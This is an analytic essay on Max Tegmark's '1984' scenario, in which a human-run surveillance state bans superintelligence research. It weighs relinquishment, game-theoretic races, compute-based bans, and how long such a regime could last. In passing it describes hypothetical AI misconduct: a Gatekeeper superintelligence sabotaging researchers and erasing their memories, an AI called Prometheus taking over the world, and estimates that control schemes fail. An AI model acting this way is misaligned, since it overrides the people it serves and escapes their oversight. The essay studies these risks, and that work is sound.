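# Max Tegmark's "1984" scenario: a surveillance state that bans superintelligence research

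## What is the "1984" scenario, and what does Tegmark say it gains and loses?

"1984" is a hypothetical future in which a worldwide surveillance state, run by people, stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at virtually every mental task. It comes from the popular book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). Max Tegmark is a physics professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Chapter 5 of the book sketches twelve scenarios for the coming millennia, and "1984" is the tenth. Tegmark calls them aftermath scenarios because each describes a world that could follow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a human. The name "1984" comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

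Tegmark doesn't offer the twelve scenarios as forecasts. At the end of chapter 4 he calls "what will happen" a trick question, because people are building the AI and so have a large say in how things turn out. He would rather they asked what they want to happen. Chapter 5 therefore opens with seven questions for the reader, including whether there should be superintelligence, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. He recommends writing down tentative answers and checking them again after the last scenario. He made a similar point on the radio in 2017, in Science Friday's *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years*, saying we should ask what we can do today to make the outcome good. He puts no probability on any scenario and admits that many of them are "thin on details". The "1984" scenario runs to only a few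 pages.

### The story

Tegmark presents the 1984 scenario to readers not won over by the chapter's earlier ones, in which AIs rule people kindly, hide from them, work for them as slaves, exterminate them or keep them in zoos. These readers may think things are "pretty nice the way they are right now" and want to keep our technology as it is, without worrying about AI driving us extinct or dominating us. In response, he describes a global totalitarian state (the 1984 state, for short).

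Tegmark reaches the "1984" scenario through relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology. He recalls the Luddites, who resisted the machines of the Industrial Revolution in Britain and lost, and whose name is now mostly an insult. The idea has found new support among environmentalists such as Bill McKibben, and many so-called neo-Luddites hold the fairly mild view that society should allow a new technology only if it's confident the technology will do more good than harm. Tegmark argues that enforcing broad relinquishment would take a world totalitarian state, since whoever kept the technology would eventually overpower whoever gave it up, and that modern surveillance could make such a state more durable than past regimes.

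At some unspecified date, "sufficiently powerful forces" decide to set up the global state and find the equipment so nearly complete that they need to do little more than switch it on. Tegmark doesn't say who these forces are, and they don't end up in charge. He writes that, as in Orwell's novel, ultimate power lies with a human-made bureaucratic system rather than a traditional dictator. Everyone is a pawn in a chess game "whose draconian rules nobody is able to change or challenge." People use the surveillance technology to keep one another in check, and the faceless, leaderless state lasts for many millennia and keeps Earth free of superintelligence.

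In Tegmark's scenario, the state has long since deleted the idea of superintelligence from the official historical records, and it forbids advanced AI research. Most people don't lament what they're missing, because they don't know about it. Occasionally a freethinker dreams of a more open society, where knowledge can grow and rules can change, but only those who learn to keep quiet last. Tegmark compares them to sparks that flicker alone and never start a fire.

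Humans run the 1984 state without superintelligence, since the point of the state is to prevent it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a crib sheet that the institute published alongside the book, attributes the halt to "a human-led Orwellian surveillance state" and expressly not to an AI. The state does use weaker AI. Tegmark has in mind machine learning well below the human level that searches everyone's calls, purchases and movements for signs of sedition. The ban therefore has to be selective, but he is vague about what it covers. He writes "certain kinds of AI research" in his summary table and "advanced AI research" in the story. Other fields may have stopped too. Freethinkers in the scenario have to dream of a society where knowledge can grow, so presumably it isn't growing much in theirs, and Tegmark opens the next scenario by referring back to "stagnant totalitarianism."

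### How much of this does Tegmark assert?

Halfway through the passage, Tegmark shifts from argument to fiction in the middle of a sentence. He writes that political opposition has so far prevented a full-scale surveillance system, but that we're well on our way to building the infrastructure for one. After a dash, the sentence describes a future in which people turn the system on.

Tegmark means the part before the dash literally. He thinks that broad relinquishment requires a totalitarian state. He says that past totalitarian states generally proved unstable, and that the technology to record everyone's calls, emails, web searches and card payments already exists. These are claims about the real world that one can dispute with evidence. The leaderless bureaucracy, the deleted records, the silent freethinkers and the many millennia come after the dash, and he gives no separate argument for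 them apart from the remark about people keeping one another in check.

The story even conflicts slightly with the argument. Tegmark says surveillance technology offers new hope to would-be autocrats, yet the resulting state has no autocrat, and he doesn't explain why the people who switched it on would give up control of it. He may have only wanted the parallel with Orwell. The only thing he says in the scenario's favor is that it works, and he never recommends it.

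### The other ways of not getting there

In most of the twelve futures, superintelligence arrives and either lives with humans or replaces them. In the other five, it never arrives, or it arrives once and blocks or erases every further attempt to build it.

| Scenario | Who or what prevents superintelligence | How | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | A human-run world state | Surveillance and a ban on certain AI research | Freedom, the growth of knowledge, all that only superintelligence could provide |
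| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence with that one goal | It watches for rival projects, then discourages or sabotages them | Technological progress past a certain point |
| Egalitarian utopia | Nobody in particular | People lack incentives to build it | Possibly conscious robots work as slaves, and the arrangement may not last |
| Reversion | People who already have a superintelligence | They wipe out modern technology and everyone who understands it | Most of humanity, and any defense against natural disasters |
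| Self-destruction | Nobody on purpose | Humanity goes extinct first | Everything |

Among Tegmark's other scenarios, the Gatekeeper most resembles the 1984 state. He imagines it also watching people, but as unobtrusively as it can. It might begin by spreading ideas about the virtues of human self-determination. If some researchers persisted, it could discourage them, then distract them, and as a last resort sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase their memories of their progress. Everyone else can live more or less as they please. A human bureaucracy can't target people so precisely, which is presumably why it has to frighten the whole population to stop a few laboratories. But a Gatekeeper requires somebody to build a superintelligence first and give it exactly the right goal, a risk that people in the 1984 state have declined to take.

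Reversion also requires a superintelligence to exist first. Tegmark has it follow the victory of the Omegas, a fictional team whose AI, Prometheus, takes over the world at the start of the book. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science. Robots raze the cities, the survivors learn early medieval farming, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys Prometheus and the last of the robots. The resulting delay lasts a little over a thousand years. So of the three scenarios in which somebody deliberately prevents superintelligence, "1984" is the only one that people could attempt without already having a superintelligence, which seems to me the strongest reason to take such a brief sketch seriously.

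The egalitarian utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, looks like the painless option. Robots make whatever anyone asks for, property no longer exists, and everybody gets a guaranteed income. In his end-of-chapter summary, Tegmark says people there lack incentives to build superintelligence. He is less sure in the sketch itself, where he notes that the novel doesn't explain the absence of superintelligence and suspects that advancing technology would produce it sooner or later. This society also has surveillance. Neural implants link all willing citizens to a network whose computers monitor what they see and hear, and can switch off their muscle control if they seem about to commit a crime. Surveillance is harsher under the benevolent dictator, a superintelligence that fits everyone with a bracelet capable of sedating or executing the wearer, though most of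 its subjects approve. People in both scenarios get plenty in return, while people in the 1984 state get protection from a danger they have never heard of.

### What people keep and what they give up

The gain is that no AI drives humanity extinct or dominates it. Humans stay in charge of the planet, at least in the sense that nothing else controls it.

It is debatable whether this counts as human control. One of Tegmark's seven questions is whether the reader wants humans or machines in control, and "1984" is awkward for anyone who answered "humans" without much thought. Humans keep control as a species, since people made the system and staff it, but no individual can change its rules. Someone who feared superintelligence because it would take decisions away from people would get a world where no person can change a decision either.

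The other loss is everything that only superintelligence could bring. Tegmark doesn't itemize it here, but his earlier scenarios suggest its scale. In one, the benevolent dictator abolishes poverty and uses nanotechnology to repair human bodies, so nobody need worry about disease. People in the 1984 state presumably go on dying of illnesses that a superintelligence could have cured. Most of them feel no regret because the records office keeps them from knowing what they have missed. Their lack of regret makes the state easier to run, but it doesn't make the loss smaller, unless one thinks that people can lose only what they know about.

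Tegmark raises another drawback of the Gatekeeper that he doesn't repeat for "1984." He says critics of the Gatekeeper could argue that if spreading life through the cosmos requires the help of superintelligence, forbidding it might leave us "forever trapped in our Solar System." The argument doesn't depend on who forbids superintelligence, so it applies to the 1984 state as well. The human version looks worse in one respect, because a state that survives by watching everyone has an obvious motive to keep everyone within view, whereas a Gatekeeper would let people leave if they could build starships unaided.

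In another respect it may be milder, depending on which of Tegmark's descriptions one accepts. His summary table has the state curtail progress "permanently," while the story has it last "many millennia." He expects the warming Sun to boil away Earth's oceans in about a billion years, so a delay of ten thousand years would be comparatively short, and a civilization that outlived its surveillance state could still expand into space. If the state never ended, his objection to reversion would also apply, that humanity without advanced technology is waiting for the next big asteroid. He says that dealing with such threats takes technology we haven't yet developed. The 1984 state might develop some of it, since the ban he describes is on AI research, but that seems unlikely in a society where knowledge doesn't grow.

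Tegmark does not mention that a single world state might also reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, since it would have no rival power to fight by mistake. In the self-destruction scenario, he estimates that this risk is probably higher than one in a thousand per year. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of such a war within 10,000 years would be about 99.995%. The state could still have a civil war, and he never says that it disarms, but on his own numbers this gain might be worth as much as the protection from AI.

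### No favorite

Tegmark ends the chapter without choosing a scenario. He asked friends and colleagues about the scenarios and found "no consensus whatsoever"; people who liked one tended to be bothered by some part of it. This is informal, weak evidence about human preferences, but he doesn't base much on it. In his final summary, he says that all twelve scenarios involve objectionable elements, and he concludes that the conversation about goals needs to continue.

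Tegmark also surveyed the public. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the first 14,866 people's answers on whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of the twelve futures they preferred. Over 50,000 people had taken part by the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). They were volunteers who had found a page about the book, so even a large majority for or against "1984" would be weak evidence of what other people think.

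A later poll of a broader public, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% of 2,000 US adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. For "expert-level" AI, a lower bar, 40% wanted a halt until there was proof of safety and control, and another 17% wanted it never developed. The 1984 state enforces a permanent ban, but these figures don't measure how much surveillance people would accept to get one.

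## Does stopping superintelligence require a world police state?

Tegmark calls a global totalitarian state "the only viable path to broad relinquishment of technology" because of defectors, meaning countries or groups that keep a transformative technology when others give it up. He expects defectors to gradually grow rich and powerful enough to take over.

His one historical example is the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but hadn't developed firearms as aggressively as the Europeans, and he says they "stood no chance." Britain did win easily. In 1842 the Qing government ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay a large indemnity. But China hadn't given up guns. Qing soldiers had muskets and cannon, mostly of old designs. The war shows that falling behind is dangerous, whatever the reason, but it is weak evidence about deliberate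 bans.

Japan is a closer case. Its rulers had shut out most foreign trade for two centuries when American warships forced the country to open up in the 1850s. Within 15 years Japan had a new government, which quickly copied Western industry and weapons. Isolation collapsed, as Tegmark would predict, but no foreign power took over the country.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a defector starts with one-twentieth of the others' output, and the others grow by 2% a year. If the defector grows at a rate g, the ratio of its output to theirs rises by a factor of (1 + g)/1.02 each year, so it catches up after ln 20 / ln((1 + g)/1.02) years. That is about 154 years at 4% growth and about 40 at 10%. To catch up in a decade, the defector would have to grow by about 38% a year.

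If the forbidden technology adds only a few percentage points to a defector's growth, other countries have generations to impose sanctions or to change their minds and resume using the technology. The argument is stronger for a technology that produces gains very fast. Output may also be the wrong measure, because a defector with a decisive weapon needn't wait for its economy to catch up. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1820 was about six times the size of Britain's, yet Britain won the First Opium War two decades later.

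### Drexler, Kurzweil and Joy

Tegmark says that Ray Kurzweil and K. Eric Drexler come to the same conclusion, and Kurzweil mostly does. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he says that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the advance of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He adds that even this would probably fail, a point Tegmark leaves out. Dangerous work would go underground, and responsible researchers would lack the tools to build defenses. Kurzweil does support what he calls fine-grained relinquishment. For example, he would like nanotechnologists to agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and he doesn't suggest that this would require a police state.

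Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gives Tegmark's argument weaker support. Drexler worries mainly about tiny self-copying machines, and he doubts that either restraint in one country or a negotiated worldwide ban would stop them. If one country held back, others could continue, and inspectors would struggle to find work that is so easy to hide. He wants the democracies to stay ahead and build defenses. This supports Tegmark's premise about defectors better than his conclusion about totalitarianism.

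Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, took the other side in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," a 2000 essay in *Wired*. He wanted people to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge and thought that verifying that they had stopped would be hard but possible. He also observed that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work.

Joy's observation matters here because Tegmark's argument for a totalitarian state is about *broad* relinquishment, giving up technology in general, while the 1984 state bans only certain kinds of AI research. The argument therefore doesn't quite fit the state he describes. Under a narrow ban, the rest of the economy can keep growing and inspectors have much less to look for. But a narrow ban doesn't by itself remove the problem, because Tegmark's reasoning applies to any single technology that is transformative enough, as superintelligence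 presumably is. A country that alone had a superintelligence could skip the 40 years, but only if the superintelligence obeyed it.

### If the defector loses too

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 if B can control it; −10, −10 if not |
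| A builds | 5, 0 if A can control it; −10, −10 if not | 1, 1 if they can control it; −10, −10 if not |

If countries can control the superintelligence they build, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever country B does, country A does better by building (5 instead of 3 if B refrains, 1 instead of 0 if B builds). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. This is a simplified version of Tegmark's 2017 argument, and an enforcer over both countries looks like the obvious remedy. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, a country that builds one alone goes from 3 to −10, so neither country gains by defecting.

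Real governments would be unsure whether they could control superintelligence. Let p be the chance that it escapes control, and assume this chance is the same whether one country builds it or both do. Building alone is then worth 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p. That beats the 3 each country gets when both hold back only if p is below 2/15, about 13%. Above that, neither country wants to be the only builder. But if A is convinced that B will build anyway, A should build too, since the risk of ruin is the same either way and A does better if control works. So both holding back is stable, and so is a race. The outcome depends on whether each country believes the other will hold back. They most need good evidence about each other's laboratories, and getting it takes much less than a world government.

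But the two countries have to roughly agree about p. A government that puts it at 5% will want to build, however frightened everyone else is. People who have thought hard about the question disagree widely. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in November 2025, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could legally launch superintelligence without meeting any safety standards. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. They weren't estimating quite the same thing, but with these payoffs, building alone is a terrible idea at Tegmark's figure and attractive at Ball's.

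Tegmark's figure rests partly on a calculation he made with three MIT students, in which a popular scheme for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. The failure of one scheme is weaker evidence than the number suggests, since developers might find a better one. (Tegmark invites them to publish it.)

Tegmark now makes much the same point as the table. He told Ball that there are two races, one for economic and military dominance, which countries can win with controllable tools, and a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence nobody can control. He doesn't expect China's leaders to join the second, because they like control. As evidence, he cites Elon Musk, who said he warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. Tegmark says China issued its first AI regulations within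 a month. But China already had rules for recommendation algorithms in force by March 2022, so the story is weak evidence. Tegmark seems right that the Communist Party likes control, but that gives officials a reason to avoid an AI they *believe* they can't control, and they could be wrong about which ones they can.

### Bans without a world state

Countries have already stopped or slowed some technologies without anything like the 1984 state. Human cloning is the most encouraging example. Scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and dozens of countries then outlawed human cloning. The United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration and the United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. But governments had little temptation to defect, because clones would start as babies and take eighteen years to grow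 up.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate and was violated about as badly as a ban can be. The Soviet Union joined it but kept running a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The program didn't save the Soviet Union or enable it to take over other countries. Biological weapons are a little like the uncontrolled AI in the table, because germs are hard to aim and may infect the side that released them.

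Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they do bring power. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Inspectors track uranium and reactors, and most citizens never meet an inspector. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret program before 1991, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, and some governments have resorted to bombing other countries' reactors. The treaty also let five states keep their weapons. This record is tolerable for nuclear weapons because the existing powers can deter a new nuclear state. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to ruin everyone, the same rate of failure would be a disaster.

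Tegmark uses similar examples in the debate. He points out that the law doesn't let him start plutonium research in his MIT lab, even if he promises to be careful, and that the US government has clamped down on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Ball replies that regulators in biology have physical things they can control, such as high-security labs and the companies that synthesize DNA to order, and that it's very hard to regulate "bits." Others who take the danger seriously are also pessimistic about regulation beyond one country's borders. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) subtitles his chapter on the international dimension "where every solution stumbles."

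### How much watching?

AI does have a physical bottleneck for now, since training the most capable systems takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The most detailed plan for using this bottleneck is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

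The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the team's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. People could still use existing AI models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

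Most people would hardly notice this, but AI researchers would, because the coalition would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the ban harder to verify. It would check on the people able to do such work, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of them, through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about restricting research, but they argue that it's necessary because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

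The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after about two and a half years one chip could do what 16 chips could do at the start. After six years, about $700 worth of hardware could do what $500,000 worth does now, even if chips stayed at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of efficiency gains at once, and a new approach to AI might not need big clusters of chips at all.

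This seems to me the best argument for Tegmark's original claim. A narrow ban can be enforced with limited surveillance only while the dangerous work is easy to spot. If inspectors fail to stop the research, they have to start watching people's homes instead of data centers, and the result begins to look like the 1984 state.

How soon that happens depends a lot on how well the research ban works. If the ban cut algorithmic progress from a factor of three each year to 1% a year, the fall from $500,000 to $700 would take about 660 years. That is long enough for Scher and colleagues, who want a halt of perhaps decades, until researchers have a record of solving the problem of keeping advanced AI safe, but too short for a state meant to last for millennia. In Tegmark's scenario, the permanence of the ban may be as much a reason for a police state as the ban itself.

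The agreement still involves a good deal of coercion. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. That is much faster than the defector in the growth example would catch up. So the coalition would press other states to join, with sanctions if necessary, and as a last resort its members would disrupt a project that refused to stop. The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but reply that the present course is worse, because it may leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it,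 but it doesn't show that the safeguards they suggest, such as transparency and shared control between countries, would prevent abuse.

### Tegmark's prohibition and its critics

Tegmark has since become a leading advocate of a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement has no enforcement plan. Tegmark told Ball he left the details out to build public agreement first and let experts write the law afterwards.

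In Shapira's debate, Tegmark described a law very different from the "1984" scenario. He wants something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a medicine. An AI company would have to convince independent experts, with numbers, that its system won't help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government. The law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because regulators would define the harms and companies would have to show that the risk is small enough. He compared this to nuclear reactors, which a company can't start building until it has calculated that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years.

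Ball objected that this is a licensing system, not the ban in the statement, and he had a point. He also thinks either one could go badly. A legislature that tries to define superintelligence may outlaw very useful systems, such as one that solves the great open problems of mathematics and reasons about the law better than any lawyer. A regulator with a vague mandate may block good products because they threaten somebody's job. He wouldn't much fear a Supreme Court vote on whether a given model was likely to take over the world, but he doubts that politics would keep the question that narrow.

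Ball's more serious objection is that a ban would give some approved group a monopoly. Researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so that group would have to do it. Ball suggested it might become a global cartel of governments, and he called tyranny his nightmare scenario. Tegmark's 2017 scenario was a tyranny that prevents superintelligence, whereas Ball fears one that keeps it for itself. An approval system with several competing applicants would carry less of this risk than an outright ban with one official laboratory, but Ball thinks licensing also makes tyranny more likely.

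The problem of definition came up again when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Any preventive ban has this problem, because lawmakers have to name something short of superintelligence, and AI companies may already be selling it. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover fewer ordinary products, but inspectors would have to closely examine how companies do their research.

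In the debate with Ball, Tegmark neither repeats nor withdraws his 2017 claim. Strictly speaking, he doesn't have to withdraw it, because it was about giving up technology broadly, and he now wants to stop one kind of AI while companies go "full steam ahead" with the rest. In practice, he has narrowed the claim considerably, since he thinks ordinary national regulators could enforce this prohibition. He still regards the 1984 outcome as a disaster. When Shapira asked both men for their probability of doom, Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count.

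Tegmark hasn't explained what would happen if a country refused to go along. He told Ball that he is optimistic about China partly because he is confident that its government watches its AI companies much more closely than the American government watches its own. If so, he is relying on a surveillance state after all, though only in one country and mainly to watch companies.

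## Could such a state last for thousands of years?

Tegmark expects surveillance to keep the 1984 state from collapsing as earlier totalitarian regimes did. The state's software picks out suspects from everyone's records, including phone locations and camera footage searched by face recognition, and the state neutralizes them (he doesn't say how) before they can seriously threaten it. People, presumably including officials, also use the same technology to keep one another in check, so no leader's death or change of heart can bring the system down.

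### What the Stasi lacked

For contrast, Tegmark turns to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, former Stasi lieutenant colonel Wolfgang Schmidt said that for his old service it would have been "a dream come true." Schmidt recalled that he could tap only forty phones at a time and had to drop one person to add another. According to Reason's *Former East German Stasi Officer Stunned by Extent of NSA Snooping*, that limit applied only to his department, and the Stasi as a whole could tap many more. Schmidt also had a motive to understate the Stasi's surveillance. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi and the HV A*, calls him a central figure in the effort to rewrite East Germany's history.

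The Stasi used people to make up for its limited equipment. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants, in a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, a world of eight billion would need about 45 million full-time officers. Machine learning could do most of their work and reduce the number of people whose loyalty the state depends on, an advantage no past regime had.

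East Germany fell while the Stasi was at full strength and had informants in most of the opposition groups. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the security forces, who had prepared for a crackdown, held back. The government was short of money and Soviet support and was unwilling to shoot the protesters, and more surveillance wouldn't have changed that.

Identifying plotters is also harder than recording everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 is plotting against the world state, and that its software catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags one loyal person in a thousand. It would flag about 79,000 plotters and eight million loyal people, so roughly 99% of the suspects would be innocent. A regime can survive such errors, as Stalin's did after his police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people. But the errors weaken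 the incentive to obey, because obedient people can't count on being left alone.

### Surveillance AI in use

Some evidence from China suggests that surveillance AI helps rulers. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. They found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The unrest data come from GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports, so some of the measured drop could in principle reflect censorship.

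A drop in protests over a few years is also weak evidence that a regime could survive for centuries. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. Police later traced some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

More recent evidence supports Tegmark's claim that the equipment is nearly ready. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of War could use its models, one of which ruled out mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He said powerful AI can assemble these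 scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

Amodei says the Department of War insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. If buying the data is lawful, that phrase would seem to cover analyzing it, though the department didn't announce a plan to watch Americans. Anthropic received the label on March 4, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). An appeals court upheld it 2–1 in September, but a separate ruling against the government remained in effect, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the full court will probably grant one, Morse (2026) thinks in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*.

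Tegmark took the company's side. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he calls AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance "Orwellian" and a red line. But he doesn't want basic rights to depend on a company's internal policy, so he asks lawmakers to write the limit into law. He seems right, since a government can try another supplier if one refuses. In 2017 he wrote that political opposition was the obstacle to a full surveillance system, and the dispute suggests that it still is.

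### How such regimes end

Orwell's novel covers this question more carefully than Tegmark's sketch does. A forbidden book in the novel lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence to rule. According to the book, whether the rulers keep power depends in the long run on their own state of mind.

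The economist Bryan Caplan similarly treats succession as the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he argues that this is because founders tend to be ruthless and their heirs may not be. In a passage he posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that a regime with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously far behind. He thinks this is roughly what happened to the Soviet Union. On Econlib (2010), he argued that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power," and that Stalin would have held on by murdering a few million people.

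Nobody can test that claim, and it leaves out the Soviet economy, which was in serious trouble. The Soviet Union also still had ruthless people. In August 1991 a group that included the head of the KGB tried to restore the old order. But the elite had split, and the coup failed within three days, partly because some officers wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building.

A world state has no freer neighbor for its officials to visit or envy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* says the West's example played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that a world government would have little or no chance to learn from other states' successes. Officials could still compare their lives with their ancestors'. In Tegmark's scenario, the state deletes the idea of superintelligence, but it would have to falsify much more history to prevent that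 comparison.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). In the chapter he lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats the risk as much lower than 5%. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate competition, resistance and social change. All these figures are guesses, but Tegmark's scenario starts with a regime that already has this dominance.

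His answer to the problem of succession is to have no leader. But somebody still has to appoint new officials, and 10,000 years is more than 300 generations of them, at 30 years to a generation. After Stalin, the Soviet Union was run largely by a committee whose members kept an eye on one another, and that committee chose Gorbachev, whose reforms contributed to the state's collapse. Mutual checking also depends on each official expecting to be reported if he doesn't report a disloyal colleague. If enough officials stop expecting this at the same time, the checking stops. Surveillance makes it harder for them to find out that others have stopped expecting it, which should make such a breakdown rarer, but the state has to avoid one for all 300 generations.

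### The missing ingredient

The most thorough argument that a regime could last this long relies on technology that the 1984 state may have banned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution could store a detailed record of its values, with enough copies to correct any errors. It could have AGI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers, and restart old copies of those systems to check whether the current ones still interpret the values the same way. If it had no serious rivals, it could then put down rebellions and guard against disasters.

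A state without AGI could preserve the text of its laws but would have difficulty keeping their interpretation constant. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954, when different judges interpreted the same clause of the Constitution. Finnveden and colleagues list aging and death among the past sources of instability, along with foreign intervention and technological or social change. The 1984 state has dealt with foreign intervention and perhaps with technological change, but it would still have to replace officials as they age and die.

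The state could try to keep AGI and ban only more capable AI, which Tegmark's vague wording allows. But it would then own many systems able to do AI research as well as any human, which is odd for a state trying to prevent superintelligence.

Even people who find lock-in plausible have doubted the arguments for it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* describes its author's main discussion of societies stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy." Finnveden and colleagues later supplied much of the missing argument, but only for societies that have AGI.

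### The arithmetic

If the state has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving N years is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to one half after about 0.69/p years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Even odds of survival | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
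| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 9,902 years | 93% | 50% |

A state with a 1% risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union lasted. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly risk would have to be more than 140 times lower. Caplan's highest estimate is a 25% chance that a world government, if one formed, would turn totalitarian and last a thousand years. If half of all world governments turned totalitarian, such a regime would have an even chance of lasting its first thousand years, but at the same rate of collapse, only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting 10,000.

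The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that p, the yearly risk of collapse, stays constant. A regime that has survived for three centuries has probably learned something about how to survive. If the yearly risk began at 1% and halved every hundred years, the state would have nearly one chance in four of never collapsing. To argue for lock-in is, in effect, to argue that the risk falls like this, and AGI would be a reason to expect it to. The reasons are weaker if the state relies on human officials, though the lack of foreign rivals is one.

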